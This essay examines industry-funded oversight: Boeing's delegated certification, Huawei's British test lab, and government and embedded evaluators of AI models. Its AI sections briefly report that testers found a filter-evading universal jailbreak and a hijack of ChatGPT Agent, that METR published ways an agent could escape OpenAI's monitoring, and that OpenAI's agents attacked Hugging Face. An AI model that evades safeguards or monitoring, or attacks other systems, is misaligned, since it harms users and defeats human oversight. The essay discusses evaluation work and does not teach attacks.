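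Some designees told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *Boeing news* (2024). The unit was also losing experienced people. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" over safety between senior management and other employees. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Reorganisation can make retaliation harder, but Boeing will still have the means to retaliate as long as it pays the designees.

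### Boeing's authority since the crashes

The FAA never closed Boeing's unit. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. After a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's factories, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

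The FAA has since eased the limits. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue all of them for both models. The FAA (2026) explained that its findings and Boeing's had been comparable over eight months, and that its inspectors could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. By then, the monthly limit on the 737 MAX had reached 47, according to Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026).

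The alternate weeks resemble the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, in which the federal examiners were stricter. The lack of a similar gap at Boeing is encouraging, but the FAA's announcement gave no figures. Boeing's staff also knew that the company's authority depended on the results, so they may have been more careful than usual. The comparison covers only the final check on each aircraft, which a 737 MAX with the original MCAS could have passed because the fault was in the approved design.

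FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the aim had been to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening the requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Some checks remain outside Boeing's control. In November 2026, the company still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

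The FAA seems to have done more of the design review itself on the latest models. When it certified the smaller 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Boeing (2026) listed the move to new certification processes and the pandemic among the challenges its team had faced. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October, after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026)). The FAA didn't say in its MAX 7 statement what share of the findings Boeing's designees made, so outsiders can't compare that share with the first 737 MAX, where the FAA delegated 79 of 91 activities.

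## Test facilities paid for by the companies under test

Boeing employs the people who check its designs for the FAA. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phone and internet network equipment, went further and paid for a laboratory so that the British government could learn what was inside its products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and employed its staff, yet the centre's work led to a 2019 report that the law firm Skadden called the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any national government up to then (*UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019).

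### Why Huawei paid

BT, which runs much of Britain's telecoms network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion upgrade. The parliamentary report *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2013) says the intelligence agencies worried that the Chinese state might use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic, even if Huawei had left them there by accident. GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, told the committee that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be sure of having found everything.

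The government could already demand access to source code, but it would have had to compensate BT for any losses, and officials feared the effect on trade and diplomacy. In 2010 the government suggested that Huawei set up a laboratory instead. Huawei's support for the laboratory was voluntary, but it had strong commercial reasons not to withdraw, because it wanted contracts in countries where politicians distrusted it and British approval would help.

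HCSEC received equipment, source code and access to Huawei's defect-tracking database. It had 22 staff at the start of 2013 and about 40 by the end of the decade. It looked for weaknesses in individual products and examined how British operators had combined several Huawei products in their networks. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations and three network evaluations.

Huawei was slow to cooperate at first. HCSEC needed the code for individual products and for the software platforms beneath them, but Huawei didn't begin to release both until March 2012. GCHQ also reported that senior Huawei staff had sometimes resisted requirements in order to cut costs. Operators could choose whether to use HCSEC, and in 2013 two of the five that bought from Huawei didn't.

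### Staff on Huawei's payroll

The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the laboratory and GCHQ ran it. When the committee learned that Huawei did both, it objected that the company was in effect policing itself. It wanted GCHQ to employ the staff or, if that was impossible, to audit their work and involve the government in choosing them.

GCHQ defended the arrangement by pointing out that HCSEC's director was a former GCHQ deputy director who controlled the budget and hiring, and that nobody in China decided the technical staff's pay or promotion. GCHQ also thought that Huawei employees could see more of the company's internal systems than outside contractors could, and had more influence over its engineers. The committee replied that GCHQ should have compared Huawei employees with its own staff instead. Huawei might not want to share its data with another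 company, it said, but that was no reason to keep the data from GCHQ.

The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review the government ordered in response, agreed with GCHQ. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for outsiders. But the review recommended more formal controls, and the government set up an oversight board in 2014.

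A senior GCHQ official, later the head of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, HCSEC, government departments and telecoms operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of HCSEC's senior staff, and the NCSC approved the yearly test programme. All staff had to pass the same security vetting as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed it in 2017 and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*.

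The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC every year to check whether it could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Under the board's terms of reference, the British government paid for the audit, but Huawei's deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor. The auditors examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, test planning, Huawei's cooperation and how results were reported. They found lapses such as late deliveries of equipment, but the board was satisfied each time.

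The audit didn't cover the quality of the testing or whether the arrangement as a whole was sensible. It is therefore reasonable evidence that Huawei didn't use money or management to pressure the testers, but not that the testers found the important faults. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the technical work separately and called it world-class, but GCHQ had defended the arrangement from the start and so wasn't entirely neutral.

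### From reassurance to limited assurance

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that HCSEC had done its part in providing assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated" (*Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, 2017). A year later the board could give "only limited assurance".

One reason was that HCSEC couldn't tell whether it was inspecting the right code. Other software turns a program's source code into a binary, a version that machines can execute. A clean inspection of the source code means little if the equipment is running a binary made from different code. HCSEC first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. Huawei had supplied the full code by the end of 2017, but its process for building software was disorderly. As a result, HCSEC had matched only one product by 2018,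 in a version that no British operator could use.

The laboratory had therefore spent years examining code that might have differed from the code running in British networks. This could happen without anyone putting pressure on the testers. The disorder in Huawei's systems makes an innocent explanation plausible, but a company that wanted to hide something could limit an inspection in the same way.

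The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. HCSEC had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, it found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The next release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

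HCSEC also found code in which calls that named a safe function actually ran an unsafe one. The NCSC thought some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". It didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Britain had no similar laboratory for Huawei's rivals Ericsson and Nokia, so we can't tell from the reports how much worse Huawei's code was than theirs.

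The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* again gave limited assurance. The number of vulnerabilities found was well above the previous year's. The NCSC attributed the increase to better testing and some particularly badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

### How damaging findings became public

These reports show that a laboratory can produce damaging findings about the company that pays for it. But the board, not HCSEC, wrote the reports for the National Security Adviser, who controlled their distribution. Huawei's representatives agreed to every report from 2018 to 2021, but GCHQ had the final say, so refusing would have achieved little.

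Huawei would also have found it hard to keep findings from the board. From 2012 HCSEC sent its results to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei full details of a serious vulnerability so that people in Britain could assess the danger first. But auditors found that three reports on minor problems had reached Huawei too soon that year, and HCSEC then changed its software to prevent this.

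Huawei also benefited from the reports. In Huawei (2019), its chairman, Guo Ping, claimed the latest one confirmed that the company's equipment had no "backdoors", or secret means of access. This overstated the findings, because the NCSC had said only that it didn't attribute the known defects to the Chinese state, and it still couldn't match most of the code it had seen to the products in use. But a report of careless engineering probably did Huawei less harm than an accusation of spying would have. A deliberate backdoor would have been a much harder test of the arrangement, but the board never reported one.

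The timing gives some reason to doubt the board's willingness to criticise Huawei. GCHQ demanded better control of software versions in 2010. HCSEC described many of the same problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei rejected its findings. The board still gave its reassuring conclusion in 2017. It may have needed more evidence, or GCHQ may have been slow to admit the limits of an arrangement it had defended. By 2019 the government was also reviewing who should supply Britain's 5G networks, which may have made officials more willing to speak out.

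### What Huawei fixed

Huawei repaired many individual faults but didn't convince the NCSC that it had changed how it wrote software. The board asked for a plan to improve the 4G base station, and the NCSC and the operators rejected the one Huawei produced. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement, and in 2020 the NCSC still hadn't seen a credible plan.

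In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to contain the risk. Huawei issued a patch on time, but it added a command that could switch off other layers of protection.

Another problem was that a very large number of circuit boards ran an old operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting. The NCSC identified the problem in 2017, but repairs in the networks did not begin for 18 months. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent by the end of 2020. A further 23 per cent came off the list of boards to fix because they had reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to be updated or replaced.

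By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities in the fixed-line equipment, and the board was satisfied with how Huawei had dealt with the others HCSEC reported that year. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. A laboratory that can check whether faults have been fixed still can't make a foreign company reorganise its engineering departments.

In terms of the earlier calculation, Huawei's money greatly raised the chance of detecting faults, but the chance of effective action depended largely on Huawei. The board had no power over what operators bought. The NCSC could direct Huawei to fix particular faults, and did so in 2019, but didn't consider this approach sustainable.

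In July 2020 the government made the decision that hurt Huawei most, ordering the removal of its equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports that the order followed new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from established suppliers and made the NCSC doubt that it could vouch for future products. HCSEC's findings were not the cause, though they may have made the decision easier. Ministers had read two years of them without imposing such a ban.

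Two weaknesses in HCSEC's independence appeared in the same year. Its managing director needed a letter from Huawei to control money and staff, and the letter expired in December 2020 and was not replaced until later. A contractual problem also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC tested. The board blamed this problem on uncertainty about a new telecoms security law. But Huawei also had less to gain from British approval once it had lost the 5G market, and a laboratory that depends on a company's goodwill is vulnerable when that company's incentives change.

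### Three other ways to share the cost of testing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, has long done research at a proving ground near East Liberty, Ohio. Honda bought the site in 1988 and owned it for many years, so NHTSA's researchers worked on the property of a company their agency regulated. But they were federal employees, and the agency chose their tests. In January 2015 NHTSA fined Honda $70 million for failing to report deaths, injuries and warranty claims. That suggests the agency wasn't deferring to Honda, though the fine didn't concern the research done at the site.

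The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does some research jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit body funded largely by electricity companies. They pool data and costs, but each decides separately what the results mean for regulation. In 2005 they published a joint method for estimating the risk of fires in nuclear plants. The industry later complained that the method exaggerated the danger, so joint research doesn't always produce the results the industry wants. The arrangement may still influence which questions get studied, because the industry won't pay to study a topic that interests only the regulator.

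The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is funded by car insurers, who pay out when people crash. It tests cars at its own centre in Virginia and publishes the ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a small part of the car's front hits a barrier, and eight of the first eleven models got one of the two lowest ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, but some mainly on the driver's side, where the institute was testing. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top ratings for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute would have had little reason to test the passenger side if its funders had wanted good ratings.

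| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish | Does the payer gain from leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's laboratory | Huawei | The NCSC, after consulting operators and HCSEC | The British government | Yes |
| Ohio proving ground | Honda, for many years | NHTSA | NHTSA | No, taxpayers fund the research, but the landlord could gain |
| Shared nuclear research | No single shared site | The regulator and the industry's institute together | Both | Yes, for the industry's share |
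| Insurers' crash tests | The insurers' institute | The institute | The institute | Mostly no, because unsafe cars lead to larger claims |

Owning the site seems to give a company less influence than choosing the tests or controlling publication. Huawei supplied the building but not the tests, whereas some AI companies have built benchmarks for governments to use. Ownership did cause practical problems for HCSEC in Banbury. In 2019 the United States put both HCSEC and Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade blacklist, which made it difficult for HCSEC to get some of its testing tools. Huawei had to move HCSEC into a separate company the following year.

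Like the federal crash testers, the insurers' institute can buy its cars from a dealer, whereas HCSEC could get the source code only from Huawei.

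## What AI companies supply to government evaluators

Governments that want to test an unreleased AI model depend on its developer for access, much as HCSEC depended on Huawei for source code. AI companies mainly supply this access, though some also contribute computing power, research money or tests. Taxpayers cover the testers' salaries and offices.

### Access by agreement

Neither UK AISI nor CAISSI can make a company hand over a model before release. Companies give both institutes access voluntarily and can withdraw it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the centre's earlier name, AI companies have no legal duty to act on what CAISSI tells them, and AISI has no direct regulatory powers.

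Outsiders know little about the terms of CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

Private testers tend to disclose more about the conditions they work under. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also provided a technical guide for setting up the tests and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post that reported the results (METR, 2026). A company with that power can weaken a published finding without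 withdrawing any access.

The European Union has made access compulsory. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the model may pose serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This removes the threat that companies will withdraw access, but the AI Office still needs experts who can use it, and many people with the right skills work for the companies.

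### Computing power and research money

AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government announced at the time that researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would provide up to £5 million in computing credits. Anthropic was also to provide computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

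The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, and Microsoft an unspecified amount, to a fund that now has £27 million. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of that total and nearly half of the £12 million from new backers.

This money pays outside researchers, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test OpenAI's models if OpenAI stopped contributing. The companies don't seem to pick the projects either. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed them. However, the funding project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

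Companies' influence over which questions researchers study seems a more realistic worry. Better alignment methods benefit both companies and the public, so corporate funding for that work is fairly harmless. Companies might give less money to research into how strictly governments should punish them. AISI may also be less willing to embarrass a company that helps pay for its flagship research programme, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

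### A chemistry test and some former colleagues

In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and data sets for companies and governments, published DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) it had developed with CAISSI. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They generally got half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might have a harmful use.

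Scale and CAISI have worked under a joint research agreement since February 2025. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment, but not money, to this kind of agreement, so Scale had to pay its own costs. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and would make any policy decisions. He added that Scale could easily build similar tests "over and over again" for other subjects.

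Scale isn't a neutral supplier, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, and Scale has long sold training data to AI developers. It matters who has the test questions, since a model that has seen them in training can score well whatever its real abilities. Scale says it has kept them out of circulation. CAISSI would be safer if it also kept its own private set, and writing one would help its staff learn to build the next test without Scale.

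Both institutes have hired people from the companies. CAISSI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also worked there. Both moved permanently rather than on secondment. The study of SEC accountants who missed the same errors as their former firms suggests keeping new recruits away from their old employer's models for a few years. This would be hard for a small institute, because there are so few frontier developers that each recruit would be kept from a large share of its work.

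### What each institute can afford

Published comparisons put CAISSI's budget at about a sixth, an eighth or a tenth of AISI's, mainly because they count CAISSI's money differently. Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year. CAISSI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years, and Transformer adds half of it to reach $15 million for 2026. AISI has put its own funding at £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, which is almost nine times CAISSI's regular budget and almost six times its budget with the loan. The Federation of American Scientists gives the ratio as a tenth and also cites AISI's initial £100 million, but that was start-up funding and shouldn't be compared with an annual budget.

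| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a two-year loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISSI | Small, but with strong technical skills |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Publication | Still publishes research, and developers publish some of its findings | No model assessments since June 2026 |

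AISI also seems to have more influence within its government. It contributes to the work of British regulators and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which oversaw the Huawei laboratory. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

### Faults found and faults fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic described some of the institutes' earlier findings in September 2025. CAISSI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by making engineering changes and training its filters further.

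Government testers also found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past Anthropic's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. It disguised the exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic said it restructured the safeguards in response, instead of only blocking that method. This was a better result than HCSEC got from Huawei, which mostly fixed individual faults.

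These accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose and benefit from looking responsive. Still, the institutes evidently found faults the companies had missed, and the companies fixed at least some of them.

More recently, Transformer reports, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. CAISSI may have found fewer because it has less money and fewer people. It may also have found some that the government kept private, and from June it was no longer free to publish its own reports.

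### CAISSI under the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, became acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

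In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News.

CAISSI also had little influence on the government's main decisions about AI models that year. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISSI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

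In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November ABC News reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

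This is political control, which is a different threat from regulatory capture. In capture, the industry itself helps to bring about the change, whereas the White House removed Burns partly because it disliked an AI company. There is no evidence that the companies asked for CAISI's silence, and OpenAI had called for the centre to get more money and support.

Political control can be useful because it makes unelected testers answerable to an elected president. Some observers told ABC News that being closer to the president could also bring CAISSI more prominence and money, and AISI's influence comes partly from its ties to the prime minister's office. But a government can suppress a finding because it would embarrass an ally, slow an industry it wants to promote, or help a company it dislikes. Political control can also lead to capture, because an AI company can lobby the White House to restrain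 CAISSI. Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will tone down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry.

The remedies differ too. Stopping a president from removing the director of CAISSI would take a law that sets out its duties, protects the director and requires it to publish. A ban on gifts and a waiting period before staff join AI companies would not stop a removal. A bill in the House of Representatives would put CAISSI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

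A small budget makes an institute more dependent on companies, because it can't build enough tests or hire enough engineers of its own. It also makes the institute easier for politicians to sideline. Moving three senior officials would disrupt a small centre much more than one the size of AISI, and if the centre had never had the money to publish many reports, few people outside the government would notice when they stopped. But a larger budget isn't enough by itself. Even with $88 million a year, CAISI would have had to stop publishing when the administration told it to.

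### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The evaluators come from private organisations, but governments may come to rely on their findings. The companies had pledged to work with independent evaluators under a voluntary agreement with the White House, and ABC News noted that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

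Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people or competitors, but that outsiders with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially.

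Anthropic gives six METR employees equipment, workspace, and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. Terms vary between the pilots, and the two with the most detailed public terms are narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

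| Assessor | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no announced end date | Internal tools, much as an employee would have | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and can decline to confirm what staff said |
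| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce but covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

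Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

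METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

Some researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both.

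### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an embedded assessor can achieve and how the host company can limit that work. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

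METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

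METR has also criticised Anthropic's account of the risks. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had read the confidential version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate at just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

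METR was harsher about another part of the risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. In an October 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling the danger out. Like HCSEC, METR can evidently criticise the company it depends on for access.

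### What experts worried about in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is the best study of how AI companies influence policy, but it predates these arrangements. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the number of interviews, out of 17, in which experts picked each one.

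| Way of influencing policy | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions get discussed) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for instance by funding them | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status (officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives) | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

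Some experts considered a company's choice of how to measure safety a form of agenda-setting, which is a reason to care who writes a benchmark and who picks its subject. Others mentioned companies funding technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer thought extra technical expertise made the most extreme regulation somewhat less likely, which could mean that the expertise improves the rules or weakens them.

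Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed whether companies might use rules to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's concern.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important and don't measure its effect. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The list may also have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against citing their study as evidence that it has.

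### Does access buy restraint?

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outside testers need company support. They used to receive a model shortly before its release. But a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

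METR's findings support this. METR could hardly have estimated how fast Anthropic was improving without data from inside the company. Outside review may also make companies' reports more accurate. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. This is good evidence that testers need deep access, but it doesn't show that the access has to be voluntary, since a law could compel it, as the EU's does.

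The opposing argument is that testers will hold back if a company can throw them out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the commentator SE Gyges, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the examiners stationed inside banks. But banks can't expel their examiners, and an examiner at Goldman Sachs still worried that tough questions would make the bank less forthcoming.

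Companies' conditions clearly limit what the public learns. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transluce can't publish its results on internal-only models. But such limits don't always matter much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

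Evidence that testers censor themselves is much weaker. There is no public case of a tester softening a finding to keep its access, or of an AI company ending access because of criticism. In October 2026 METR published several ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring, and the following month OpenAI announced a preliminary agreement with METR for another assessment. But self-censorship would leave little trace, and companies may tolerate criticism that causes them only some embarrassment. They haven't yet faced a finding from an embedded assessor that would force them to abandon a major product.

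Researchers could learn more by comparing what testers tell a company with what they publish. OpenAI's safety committee will be able to make this comparison for Transluce because it will receive the full report, while the public will see only the redacted version.

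## Proposals for AI oversight paid for by the industry

METR and the other embedded assessors can work inside AI companies only because the companies let them. During 2026, company executives, think tanks and members of Congress proposed more permanent arrangements for testing frontier models, most of which the companies would fund. The proposals differ in who would govern the testing, who would write the tests, and whether anyone could stop a release.

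### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body similar to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would test. He expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community.

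The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Review would be voluntary at first, so nobody could block a release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model developed in any country would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

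AI companies would help to develop the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, which is probably the most important part of the plan because it would make the body much less dependent on the companies. But Hassabis gives no date for the change, or for making the reviews compulsory. A board that relies on the companies for money could go on deciding that the tests weren't ready. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made a similar complaint about the voluntary phase and asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

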